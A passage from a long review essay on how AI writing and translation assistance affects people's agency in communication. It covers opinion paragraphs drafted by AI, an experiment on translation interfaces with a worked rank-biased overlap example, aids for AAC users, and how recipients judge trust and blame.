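Writers edited 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save work. This is the best support for the view that people adopt AI text because they agree with it.

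Yet readers saw the writers differently on all 29 qualities the researchers measured. On scales from 0 to 100, AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Writers also seemed friendlier and less angry. The odds of readers placing them in a higher bracket were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income. The changes were largest when the AI had only the writer's rating or list of reasons, but they persisted when it rewrote a full paragraph.

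Writers seemed more extreme in the study by Röttger and colleagues, whereas the essays about money more often took no side when a chatbot wrote much of them. This difference is probably due to what the model was given. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's position, which it stated firmly. A chatbot given only a question may well present both sides. In either case, the text can misstate how strongly the person feels.

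Röttger and colleagues call all these changes distortions, but they measured how much two impressions of a writer differed and did not test which was more accurate. A well-informed person who writes awkwardly may seem ignorant in her own words, and the AI version may correct that. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unsure gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for writers who already seemed confident. Some of the writers who seemed unsure may have been confident but had trouble expressing it.

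Writers did object to some of the changes. Asked to rate how acceptable various effects of AI would be from 0 to 100, they gave seeming clearer an average of 80.8 but seeming more extreme only 35.0. In a second study, the researchers warned writers that AI tends to have such effects. As in the autocomplete experiments, the warnings made no reliable difference, either to how often writers edited or to how much they liked the AI paragraphs. Writers may have accepted a slightly more extreme paragraph because it was clearer, or may not have noticed that the warning applied to the text in front of them.

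In two further studies, AI paragraphs changed readers' opinions more than human ones did, and readers trusted the writers of AI paragraphs with slightly more money in a game. Both effects were largest for the paragraphs that most changed how the writer came across.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. The increase in apparent extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model wrote several versions and a program, trained on the readers' ratings, selected the one likely to come across most like the writer's own text. But the selected paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent.

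## When more control made the conversation worse: an experiment with machine translation

In the study of political opinions, writers could read the AI's paragraph and change it before anyone else saw it. People who depend on machine translation often can't check the output this way. A tenant who writes to her landlord in Mandarin chooses her own words, but the landlord reads the software's English translation, and the tenant may not know enough English to tell whether it matches what she meant.

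Xiao and colleagues describe the usual translation tool as two boxes. The user types in one and the translation appears in the other. She may be able to read the translation before sending it, but she generally can't change it. Their experiment, the most direct test so far of the drawbacks of agency in a conversation, gave people three ways to influence the translation. Speakers who could edit the English felt more in control and raised more topics, but they and their partners agreed less at the end about what mattered.

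### Recognising a poor phrase and producing a better one

Professional translators keep control of machine translation through *post-editing*, in which the software produces a first version and the translator revises it before anyone uses it. This saves time and leaves the final wording to the translator, who is fluent in both languages and can fix any errors she notices.

People who can't read the translation at all have no such control. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues) studied 452 people in a public museum and found that those who didn't know both languages often relied on translations too much, because they had no way to evaluate them and no alternative. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tests whether automatic feedback helps such people. Participants who speak only English decide whether a Spanish version of official COVID-19 advice is good enough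 to give to a neighbour, first on their own and then with one of four kinds of feedback on its quality.

Many immigrants are somewhere in between, because they recognise more English words than they can produce. Second-language researchers call this the recognition and production gap. One message in the experiment was a question about two houses, of which "one is a single floor, one is a third floor". A Mandarin speaker with moderate English might well sense that the second phrase is wrong, but to fix it she has to come up with "has three floors" or "is on the third floor", and know which she needs.

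Without software, second-language writers get around the gap between what they can recognize and what they can produce by consulting model texts or asking native-speaker colleagues. Xiao and colleagues designed one interface that needs only recognition, one that also needs production, and one that helps with production by supplying phrases.

### Forty-five pairs choosing a house

The researchers recruited 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States and 45 native English speakers who lived there and knew a lot about choosing housing. The immigrants rated their own English at 4.56 out of 7 on average. Each immigrant chatted by text with one of the native speakers for 30 minutes.

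Each had information the other lacked. The immigrant received a profile of an invented family, including its income and budget. The local resident received details of two houses, including local price trends. Together they had to work out what the family should consider when choosing between the houses. The immigrant wrote in Mandarin and saw every message in both languages, while the local resident saw only English.

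Each pair used one of three interfaces, so there were about 15 pairs for each:

- **Labels.** The immigrant could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate the translation but couldn't change it. The partner saw the English message and the rating.
- **Editing.** The immigrant could rewrite the English before sending it. The partner saw only the final version.
- **Editing with paraphrases.** The immigrant could also look at two rewordings by a language model and borrow from them. Again, the partner saw only the final version.

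| | Labels | Editing | Editing with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' rating of their own agency (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Partners' rating of the immigrants' agency (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.73 | 5.87 |
| Topics raised per pair | 6.20 | 7.93 | 9.00 |
| Immigrants' follow-up messages per topic | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement between partners' final rankings (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

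Editing raised the immigrants' sense of agency by 1.6 points over labels. Adding paraphrases raised it almost no further, although people looked at them for 30 per cent of their messages and borrowed words from them in 20 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ratings were already so high with plain editing that they had little room to rise. Another possible reason is that people were often replacing one AI system's wording with another's, since 63 per cent of the words they changed came from the paraphrases. In the writing experiments, accepting more AI text usually went with a weaker sense of control.

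Two research assistants sorted the messages by hand to count topics. In the exchange about the two houses, the question of which would be easier to live in counted as a new topic. The local resident then asked whether anyone in the family had trouble with stairs, and the immigrant replied that the children were six and eight and might get hurt. These messages counted as follow-ups. A message such as "Okay, I get it" counted as neither.

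The immigrants account for most of the differences in both counts. They opened an average of 4.35 topics with labels, 5.04 with editing and 6.12 with paraphrases, while the local residents opened about three whichever interface their partner had. The local residents' follow-ups also stayed at just under three per topic.

Workload did not differ reliably between the interfaces, or between immigrants and local residents.

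### How the agreement score works

The agreement score in the table is *rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which compares how the two partners ranked five considerations after the chat: cost, building condition, nearby services, contacts in the local community, and schools. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced this score for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or have only some items in common.

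The score compares the top of the two lists at greater and greater depth. At depth *d*, the agreement A(*d*) is the share of the top *d* items that appear in both lists. RBO is a weighted sum of these shares, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write as:

RBO = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × the sum of A(*d*) × *p*^*d* over all depths *d* = 1, 2, 3, ...

The parameter *p*, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the weights shrink. If *p* is 0.5, depth 1 has a weight of one half, depth 2 a quarter, and so on. Each list has only five items, so both are complete at depth 5. Agreement is 1 from there on, so the remaining weights can be added together.

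Suppose the immigrant ranks the items as cost, schools, services, condition, community, and her partner ranks them as cost, condition, schools, services, community. With *p* = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Depth | Items in both lists so far | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost | 1/1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | cost | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | cost, schools | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
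| 4 | all but community | 4/4 | 0.0625 | 0.063 |
| 5 and beyond | all five | 5/5 | 0.0625 | 0.063 |

The total is 0.83. If the partner had put condition first and cost second, only the first row would change, from 0.5 to 0, and the score would fall to 0.33. At this setting, the score depends heavily on whether the partners agree about the most important thing. If seven more of the 15 pairs agreed on first place and nothing else changed, that would produce a gap of about 0.23, the same as the gap between labels and editing.

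Xiao and colleagues don't report their value of *p*, which makes the scores hard to interpret. It can't have been 0.9, the value that Corsi and Urbano use in one of their comparisons. With *p* = 0.9, even two people who put the five items in opposite orders would score 0.74, well above any of the averages in the experiment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search, uses a stricter version of the score that stops at the end of the shorter list and counts everything beyond it as disagreement. In that version, two identical five-item lists would score 0.41 with *p* = 0.9, so an average of 0.57 would be impossible.

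With *p* = 0.5, two people who ranked the items at random would score 0.39 on average. If the researchers used a similar value, the pairs who edited agreed no better than chance after half an hour of conversation, and the pairs with labels did only moderately better. Readers can compare the interfaces without knowing *p*, since all pairs had the same kind of lists, but they can't tell whether 0.57 is a good score.

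The partners could also agree on a wrong ranking. The immigrant had read the family's profile, so a high agreement score could mean that the local resident had understood the family's needs. Or it could mean that the immigrant had adopted the local resident's view in place of her own, which would be a poor outcome for her agency. Comparing each ranking with the profile would help distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only how close the partners' rankings were to each other.

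### A discrepancy in the figures for depth

Xiao and colleagues write that pairs with labels discussed each topic in the most depth. But the averages printed beside that statement are lowest for labels, at 4.10 follow-ups per topic, compared with 5.10 for editing and 6.11 for editing with paraphrases. This discrepancy appears in both the online preprint and the typeset conference paper.

The text is probably right, and the averages for labels and for editing with paraphrases are probably swapped. The separate figures for each partner support this. Adding the immigrants' follow-ups per topic to the local residents' gives 6.66 for labels, 5.84 for editing and 5.31 for editing with paraphrases. These totals don't exactly match the pair averages, but they are in the same order as in the text. A description of the chart, written for people who can't see it, also puts labels highest.

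The printed averages would also imply an implausible difference in how much people wrote. Multiplying topics by follow-ups gives about 25 follow-up messages for a pair with labels and 55 for a pair with paraphrases, so people with the most laborious interface would have sent more than twice as many in the same half hour. If the two averages are swapped, the totals for all three groups fall between 37 and 41.

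Some of the statistics for depth contain errors too. The paper reports an F value of 30.09 for the test comparing all three groups, but its printed averages and standard errors imply about 3.6. (F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a high value is hard to attribute to chance.) For labels against plain editing, the paper gives an F of 1.98 and a p-value of .05, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about .17, which is not normally considered reliable. Only the pair-level difference between labels and editing with paraphrases remains reliable. The finding about depth is therefore probably correct in direction, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the finding about agreement.

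### Whether editing used up the speakers' attention

Xiao and colleagues suggest that searching for English words took attention that the immigrants would otherwise have used to probe their partner's answers. This fits the legislative email study, where choosing between suggested sentences took up the time that people saved on typing. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the workload scores, because people who edited did not report the extra effort we would expect if editing was so demanding.

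But the flat scores don't rule out the explanation. The questions were about the whole conversation, and someone with a fixed half hour may work equally hard whether she spends it on wording or on follow-up questions. The averaged score is also a crude measure, because the answers it combines were only loosely related to one another.

A later experiment shows that attention to wording can affect a conversation without affecting such scores. In *ChatLearn*, Qin, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) had 43 native Chinese speakers discuss social media in English with native English speakers for about an hour. All 43 could write in Chinese and have the software translate it. For 22 of them, the software also explained expressions they had found difficult and brought these back later in the chat to help them learn English. This group sent an average of 35 messages, compared with 49 for the others,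 and felt they had expressed themselves less clearly (5.27 against 6.14 out of 7). Yet the two groups did not differ reliably on either of two measures of mental load.

In interviews, some people who had the learning features said they checked translations before sending them, while some people without the features said they only glanced at theirs. Checking may explain why the first group felt they communicated less clearly, since people who look closely are more likely to find faults or worry that they have missed some. Their partners noticed no difference in communication quality. But the experiment didn't test editing, and the learning features also gave people other things to read.

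The message counts in the housing experiment are a bigger problem for the attention explanation. Multiplying the immigrants' average number of follow-ups per topic by their average number of topics gives about 23 follow-ups per immigrant with every interface. This estimate is rough, because a product of averages can differ from the average of the products, but it gives no sign that people who edited contributed less. They seem to have sent about as many follow-ups and spread them over more topics.

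So if editing did use up attention, it must have affected what people wrote about, not how much they wrote. This is possible because following up on an answer takes careful reading and thought about what is missing, while a person can open a new topic by taking the next item from the family's profile. Someone who has just spent a minute repairing a sentence may find it easier to change the topic. People who felt more in control of their English may also have been more willing to raise new subjects. In that case, the extra topics were a benefit of agency, even though they left less time for each one.

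### Whether the labels helped the partner

The interfaces differed in what the partner saw as well as in what the speaker could do. A partner who sees a thumbs-down knows that the sentence may be misleading and can ask about it, but an edited message gives him no such warning, even if its writer was unsure of it. Perhaps the labels helped the conversation and editing did not harm it.

Other studies make this plausible. *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which highlighting keywords in translated messages made them clearer and improved how people judged the collaboration. It also cites evidence that native speakers often overestimate a partner's command of the language and attribute the partner's silence to shyness.

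In their own experiment, 25 Chinese speakers worked with native English speakers over live video, once with a translation tool and once without. When the Chinese speaker used the tool, the partner saw a request for patience and could reply with an emoji or a short message. The tool lowered the Chinese speakers' workload from 4.29 to 3.63 out of 7. An earlier speaking assistant without this notice had reduced neither workload nor anxiety, and some users had worried about keeping their partner waiting. The two tools are only loosely comparable, because the earlier one suggested what to say and the later one translated. The notice also showed only that the speaker was having difficulty, whereas a thumbs-down shows which message is doubtful.

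The local residents sent about as many follow-ups per topic with labels (2.90) as with editing (2.95) or paraphrases (2.81). The extra follow-ups came from the immigrants. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that labels worked by prompting the partner to ask questions, although the local residents may have asked better questions rather than more.

The labels could also have affected the immigrants. A speaker who has just told her partner that "one is a third floor" is a bad translation has a reason to explain in her next message what she meant. With an editing box, she would fix the translation before sending it, and the fix wouldn't count as a follow-up. Some of the difference in depth could therefore come from whether speakers made repairs during the conversation or before sending. This alone wouldn't account for the higher agreement, but an explanation in a new message,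 unlike an edit the partner never sees, gives him a second version of the point and a chance to check his understanding.

Xiao and colleagues knew that labels were more visible than edits, but give two reasons not to worry about the difference. The local residents knew in advance how their partners could influence the translation, and they rated their partners' agency about equally with all three interfaces. Both reasons concern whether the residents noticed their partners' influence, and neither shows that labels and edits gave them the same information about which sentences to doubt.

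The chat logs could help settle this. If labels prompted repair, messages with a thumbs-down should have drawn more follow-ups than those with a thumbs-up. The paper doesn't report that comparison, or how often people used each label. A new experiment could distinguish the explanations more firmly by comparing four groups: labels only, editing only, both, and neither. If editing uses up attention, people who edit should reach less agreement whether or not they can also label. If the warning makes the difference, people with both should do about as well as those with labels alone.

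### No group without control

Without a fourth group, it is also unknown how pairs would have done with an ordinary tool that offers no control, because every immigrant in the experiment had some influence over the translation. If those pairs had also scored 0.34, editing would have been no worse than the tools people already use, and the finding would be that labels improve a conversation. If they had scored 0.57, editing would have made the conversation worse and labels would have made no difference. The experiment shows that the interfaces with more control led to less agreement than the one with less, but not that some control is worse than none.

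For the same reason, it can't show that labels preserved any agency. Xiao and colleagues conclude that all three interfaces helped sustain agency, but the average of 4.34 for labels is close to the middle of the scale, and people with no influence might have given a similar rating.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only about 15 pairs per interface. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference in agreement between labels and plain editing could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.40. The researchers say they corrected for making several comparisons, which requires stronger evidence from each one, but the printed p-values match uncorrected ones. Multiplying them by three, the usual correction for three comparisons, keeps the p-values for both differences in agreement below the conventional threshold of .05, at about .04 for plain editing and .03 for editing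 with paraphrases. The p-value for the difference in topics between labels and plain editing rises to about .10, so that difference is no longer statistically significant.

The translation model was an open-source model from 2020, well behind current systems. A better model would give people less to correct, so editing would probably disrupt the conversation less, but it might also add less to their sense of agency. One person in the *ChatLearn* experiment looked at one or two translations, found them "quite good" and then stopped paying much attention. If most people do the same, an editing box will rarely slow the conversation down, but people will seldom use it to correct the remaining mistakes.

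English proficiency could also change the result. Fluent speakers can repair a sentence quickly, so editing should distract them less. Xiao and colleagues expect people with weaker English to benefit most from labels, because reading and judging two paraphrases itself takes effort. They recommend labels when the reasons behind someone's needs matter most, and editing when the aim is to cover many needs in one conversation. They also propose, but did not test, software that points out when a misunderstanding would be serious, so that people edit only then.

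### Measuring the conversation instead of the translation

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model or added the missing group. But researchers have begun to judge machine translation by what the conversation achieves, as this experiment did, as well as by the accuracy of each sentence. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) describes a framework in which two people, or two language models playing people, write in different languages and see only translations of each other's messages. Another model then checks whether meaning stayed consistent over the conversation and whether the two reached their goal.

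*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) has AI agents play a strategy game in two groups that speak different languages. In separate comparison games, the agents share a language, send no messages, or receive random messages. The housing experiment would have benefited from a similar baseline, since rankings from pairs who had never talked would have shown how much agreement the conversations added.

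Simulated speakers would make it easier to run many more pairs and to compare labels, edits and plain translation. They could show how much a partner gains from knowing which sentences to doubt. They are less suited to measuring the downside of editing, because the downside that Xiao and colleagues propose arises in people who can't rewrite a phrase, and a language model that can translate a phrase can usually rewrite it too.

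## People who gain agency from AI assistance

The legislative staff, the people asking for promotions and the people answering email on their phones could all have written their messages without help. The AI's words replaced their own, so it isn't surprising that many felt less in control. Other people can't write the message unaided, or can't finish it before the conversation has moved on. If software writes half of a reply that such a person would otherwise never have sent, she has more influence on the conversation than if she had stayed silent, even though her AI reliance score of 0.5 looks like a loss of control.

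### How slow typing limits a conversation

People who can't rely on speech often use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), such as a device that reads typed text aloud. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, put ordinary speech at 120 to 185 words a minute. AAC users who type with one finger or with their eyes usually type 8 to 10. Those who use switch scanning, stepping through letters or words and selecting them with a switch, average about 1.7. At these rates, a 12-word sentence takes about five seconds to say, more than a minute to type and about seven minutes to enter by switch.

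A silence of more than three seconds feels awkward, so the other people in a conversation may have changed the subject before a typed answer is ready. Many devices store phrases for reuse, which works well for ordering in a restaurant but badly for telling a friend about the weekend. Waller has watched experienced users tell a story to one person and then retype all of it for the next, even though the device had saved a copy. To reuse it, they would have had to leave the keyboard, remember where the copy was stored and change it to suit the new listener.

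Control over wording can conflict with control over timing, especially in jokes. *Why So Serious?* (2024) studied how AI could help AAC users make funny comments in time. The University of Maryland's *Should AI Tell a Joke With You or for You* explains that typing a joke gives the user full control but is slow, while a joke button is quick but impersonal. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that some AAC users in the 2024 study were willing to give up some authorship for speed, while others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves. Choosing speed can be an exercise of agency, because a joke that arrives a minute late doesn't do what the person wanted, even if she wrote every word.

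### What AAC users gain and what they fear losing

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try a language model that turned very short inputs into full phrases. It could extend a brief reply, answer a question about the user's life or phrase a request for help. For example, if someone asked how things were going and the user typed "OK", the model might offer "It's going pretty OK" or "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants thought such phrases could save time as well as physical and mental effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. Keeping the user's meaning matters too, since a person who is only OK may not want to tell a friend that she is doing well.

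*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) measured the gain in speed. In its system, SpeakFaster, people type a heavily abbreviated sentence and language models expand it. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, typed with their eyes 29 to 60 per cent faster than with conventional methods. Another 19 people, who did not use AAC and typed by hand on a phone, also needed fewer keystrokes, but their speed changed little, as with the combined system in the phone study of email replies. So help that barely speeds up someone who types easily can be valuable to someone for whom each letter is hard work. Eye typing would still be much slower than speech, since a 60 per cent increase would only take someone from 10 words a minute to 16.

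The most detailed evidence on agency comes from one person, Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full time for more than a decade. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. Over seven months, he logged nearly 20,000 messages from his side of face-to-face conversations. He and his colleagues used them to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to continue his sentences, and he then used it daily for three months. He could accept a whole suggestion or only its first few words.

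He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, most often taking a single word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied widely. He also chose when to accept suggestions, so they may have helped mostly with sentences that were easy to write anyway. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5.

The suggestions mattered more in some conversations. When he explained his research to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed only 8 of the 25 words in one message. The message's AI reliance score would be 0.68, yet he felt that it described his work the way he would. But when he helped a friend fix some code, the model made irrelevant or invented suggestions in 66 of 68 messages, which slowed the conversation down.

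He also described losses. While he was logging his conversations, he swore less and avoided dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The finished model sometimes brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. It also seemed to steer him towards familiar topics and phrases. He once accepted a suggested sentence ending that he hadn't intended to write, because it was accurate and helpful. He felt that such suggestions let him express richer ideas with less effort. *Reactive Writers* describes the same behaviour less favourably, as people judging the software's idea instead of forming their own. Both descriptions could be true of the same sentence, and a study of one man who helped design his own tool can't show which is more common.

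Waller's prototype, GenieTalk, avoids invented content by offering only single words and sentences the user has already spoken through it. The sentences appear between the rows of the keyboard as the user types, and the user can take part of one and finish it differently. For example, "I went home last night in a taxi" can become a story about what the cat brought home. Waller, who sometimes uses AAC herself, said it was the first time she felt she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". But GenieTalk can't suggest a sentence the user has never used, so it helps more with retelling a story than with answering an unexpected question.

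### Finding the words and the confidence to send them

People who type quickly can still have trouble finding the right words or the confidence to send them. For *From Text to Self* (2024), Yue Fu, Foell and colleagues asked people to spend a week using AI tools to revise real messages before sending them, and interviewed them before and after that week. (Yue Fu is not the Fu who worked on the legislative experiment.) Across the 226 messages they analysed, participants' satisfaction averaged 7.1 out of 10.

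Participants worried less about mistakes and put off fewer replies. One managed to write while upset, and thought it would have taken another two days without ChatGPT. Others found more precise words, including one who said they usually knew the right words, but "they're just not off the top of my head". People who recognise a good phrase more easily than they produce one, like the immigrants in the translation experiment, can use the software's suggestions and still judge what fits. Some participants who spoke English as a second language felt more confident writing to large groups. A Muslim participant used ChatGPT to write a birthday message with a religious touch, and it supplied material from scripture.

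Many participants also complained that the tools wrote too much, sounded formulaic and exaggerated emotions. One wanted an email to be "3% more polite" and got something "so over the top". Another said it always took five or six attempts to get an acceptable message. Participants were more satisfied with messages in formal relationships (7.6) than in informal ones (6.3), where they cared more about sounding like themselves. They also gave higher ratings when the stakes were high, but that difference could be due to chance.

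Participants entered both their original message and the AI's version in the diary form, so they had put their point into words before the AI changed it. This may have protected their sense of authorship. One participant had expected AI help to feel inauthentic but changed his mind "because I was still the one crafting the text". The results could be less positive for people who ask for a complete draft. All the participants had used AI writing tools before, and nobody recorded a comparable week without AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how the help felt than of how much it improved their messages.

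Some people would not reply at all without AI help. Eight of the 15 people who tried *PeerPen*, the tool for supportive replies, mostly read online mental health communities without posting, and said they were uncomfortable writing supportive responses. Several became more willing to reply when the tool gave them a starting point. One had been afraid of saying the wrong thing and making the other person worse.

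Such a person can do more with the tool than without it, but the study only partly shows this. Participants answered only four or five posts each, on an imitation of Reddit, and they may be less willing to reply when a real stranger will read the answer. The tool made the task harder for one participant, because its text matched neither their voice nor what they would have said. Another, who liked having a starting point, worried that people would stop thinking about how the other person wanted them to respond. Help with phrasing can make it easier to say something supportive, but it can also let people skip working out what to say.

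### Taking advice and writing the words oneself

AI can also help with a message without writing or editing it. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle situations with other people. The researchers call asking for this kind of advice *AI-guided communication*.

Participants typically began by describing a problem, such as a quarrel, and asking what the other person might be thinking. This often calmed them down. They then asked for strategies or rehearsed the conversation, and chose their own words for the real one. In close relationships they preferred this to having AI write for them, because AI's wording sounded artificial. One man said he could have come up with the words himself, but the AI gave him "a perspective I hadn't considered before". At work they were happier to let AI write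 the message, since they mainly wanted to be polite and avoid errors. The employee with the late report could still ask only for advice, such as whether to mention her colleague's delay in front of the manager or raise it privately with the colleague, and then write the email herself.

Wan and Hwang say this kind of help preserves agency because people decide what to do and how to say it. People do control the wording, but advice can change their aims before they write anything. One participant, who is blind, wanted to go to his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused. He thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. He said this helped him understand his parents and brought him closer to his family. But the AI had only his account and couldn't know their reasons. Its explanation may have been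 right, or it may have made him more willing to accept a decision he had good reason to dispute. A few participants thought that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems in a relationship.

About half of the participants said AI had helped their relationships, and these people tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned to handle similar situations alone. Those who saw little effect on their relationships mostly wanted to keep using it, partly for emotional support. If people did learn from the advice, they gained a skill they can use without AI. But some may have used AI less because their relationships had improved and they had fewer quarrels to ask about, and nobody tested how well they communicated without it. One woman, who sounded like a good communicator with AI, was less sure that the skill was hers and wondered whether people would accept her if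 she stopped using it.

### Depending on a system one does not control

Someone who can say more with an AI system may be stuck when it fails or changes. Bandura saw this vulnerability in proxy agency, and a participant in Fu and colleagues' diary study worried about what would happen if ChatGPT suddenly disappeared. Weinberg and colleagues describe smaller failures with a model that ran on OpenAI's servers. Weinberg had to turn it off on a camping trip because his phone had no signal, and on the subway he delayed answering a question about his research until his phone reconnected at a station. Waller and colleagues point out that AAC users who put effort into learning a faster method may lose the benefit when an update changes the software.

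But AAC users already depend on devices and other people. Some prefer a skilled human partner to a powered device, and accept that the partner will sometimes misinterpret them. If an AI system lets such a person talk to a stranger without her partner there, she depends on the system instead, and may well have more control as a result. How exposed she is depends largely on what she can do without it. Weinberg could turn off the suggestions and go on typing at about 30 words a minute. People who enter 1.7 words a minute have the most to gain from AI assistance, but they are also the most exposed because they have no comparable fallback.

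They also find it hardest to refuse a suggestion. At 1.7 words a minute, replacing three wrong words takes nearly two minutes, so a person may accept a sentence that is only roughly what she means. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AAC users may accept longer predictions as they tire, so a high acceptance rate could reflect exhaustion as well as good suggestions. For this reason, Frisch and colleagues want researchers to measure more than words per minute. Users could review their logs and rate how accurate the messages were and how much agency they kept. Researchers could also check whether a conversation achieved its purpose, and whether people can still enter names and other words that the software is unlikely to predict.

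AI assistance adds to a person's agency when it helps her say what she means and she would otherwise have said it less well, too late or not at all. She must also be able to tell whether the text is right and reject it without losing her turn in the conversation. Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate AAC users without cognitive impairments, who can review a suggestion before using it. AssistiveWare's *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a position paper from a company that makes AAC software, notes that professionals worry about language models altering or inventing content. A person who can't read the suggestions would have trouble noticing if this happened. She may have more control with a limited set of phrases she already knows than with a model that produces better sentences.

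Software that runs on a person's own device would work without a signal and wouldn't need to send their conversations to a company. Weinberg and colleagues tried models small enough for this, but the results were often generic, and one model lost coherence after they trained it on his messages. They chose the cloud model because it sounded most like him in both English and Spanish. In 2025, then, he couldn't get suggestions that both sounded like him and worked offline. Better small models may since have eased this tradeoff.

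## How recipients judge sincerity, authorship and blame

Someone who uses AI to say exactly what she means still depends on the recipient to accept the message as hers. Suppose the employee with the late report apologises to her colleague in words that an AI drafted and she approved. The apology may settle the matter if he believes she meant it, but it may annoy him if he thinks she gave it no thought. Agency over a message extends to its effect, which depends partly on who the recipient thinks is speaking.

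Recipients often have little evidence of how much control a sender had over a message. In the translation experiment, for example, partners rated the speakers' agency about equally whether the speakers could edit their messages or only label them.

### Blaming the AI when a conversation fails

When a conversation goes badly, AI involvement can shift blame away from the other person. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students at an American university each exchange phone messages with a stranger. After five minutes of small talk, the two had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script that was agreeable for some students and obstructive for others. Some students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that suggested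 short replies.

Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome into percentages. WhatsApp users could split it between themselves and their partner, while Allo users could also give some to the AI. The researchers dropped 15 conversations in which the stranger's language was unusual, leaving 98. The table gives the average shares. The AI's share is what remained after the other two.

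| | Agreed, WhatsApp | Agreed, Allo | Failed, WhatsApp | Failed, Allo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: self | 51.8% | 48.3% | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| Responsibility: partner | 48.2% | 47.5% | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| Responsibility: AI | not offered | 4.3% | not offered | 15.8% |
| Trust in partner (higher is more) | 4.80 | 5.76 | 1.92 | 3.04 |

The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. For instance, pilots may get the blame for an accident that began with faulty sensors. Hohenstein and Jung found the reverse, with the AI taking blame that would otherwise have gone to a person. This blame was misplaced, at least for the partner's side of the conversation, because the partner, a stranger, never sent a suggested reply.

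Some of the 19-point drop may come from the extra option on the form, because WhatsApp users could blame only themselves or their partner. People assigned little to that option when conversations went well, but this doesn't settle the question, because they then had no blame to assign. A fairer test would have let WhatsApp users blame the app.

The trust ratings avoid this problem because both groups answered the same questions about their partner. Allo users trusted their partner more, whether or not the pair agreed. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that seeing cheerful suggestions put people in a trusting mood. But the two apps differed in other ways too, and each group had only about 25 students.

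A colleague might forgive a curt email more easily if he can blame the software, but he would then also see the sender as only partly the email's author.

### Suggested replies that help until someone suspects them

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied real conversations instead of using a scripted stranger. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose who got Google's suggested replies, and nobody could tell whether a message they received was a suggested reply.

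People who had access to suggested replies used them for 14.3 per cent of their messages, and access raised the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2 per cent. The more suggested replies someone sent, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer their partner felt to them. The partner also wrote more positively in return, even in messages they composed themselves. The researchers assigned access at random, so they could estimate these effects without assuming that heavy users were friendlier to begin with.

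After the conversation, each participant guessed how often their partner had used suggested replies. Those who guessed higher rated the partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering, regardless of the partner's actual use. The guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (.22), which explained about 5 per cent of the variation in them.

This second finding is weaker than the first because the researchers did not randomise suspicion. Some participants may have suspected that a machine was answering because they found their partner cold.

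A second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggests that any added warmth comes from the content of the suggestions. Pairs given only negative suggestions had more negative conversations than pairs given positive suggestions or Google's. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not reliably more positive than those without any. When Hohenstein and colleagues left the suggested messages out of the analysis, the differences almost disappeared.

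### Knowing, wondering and not thinking about it

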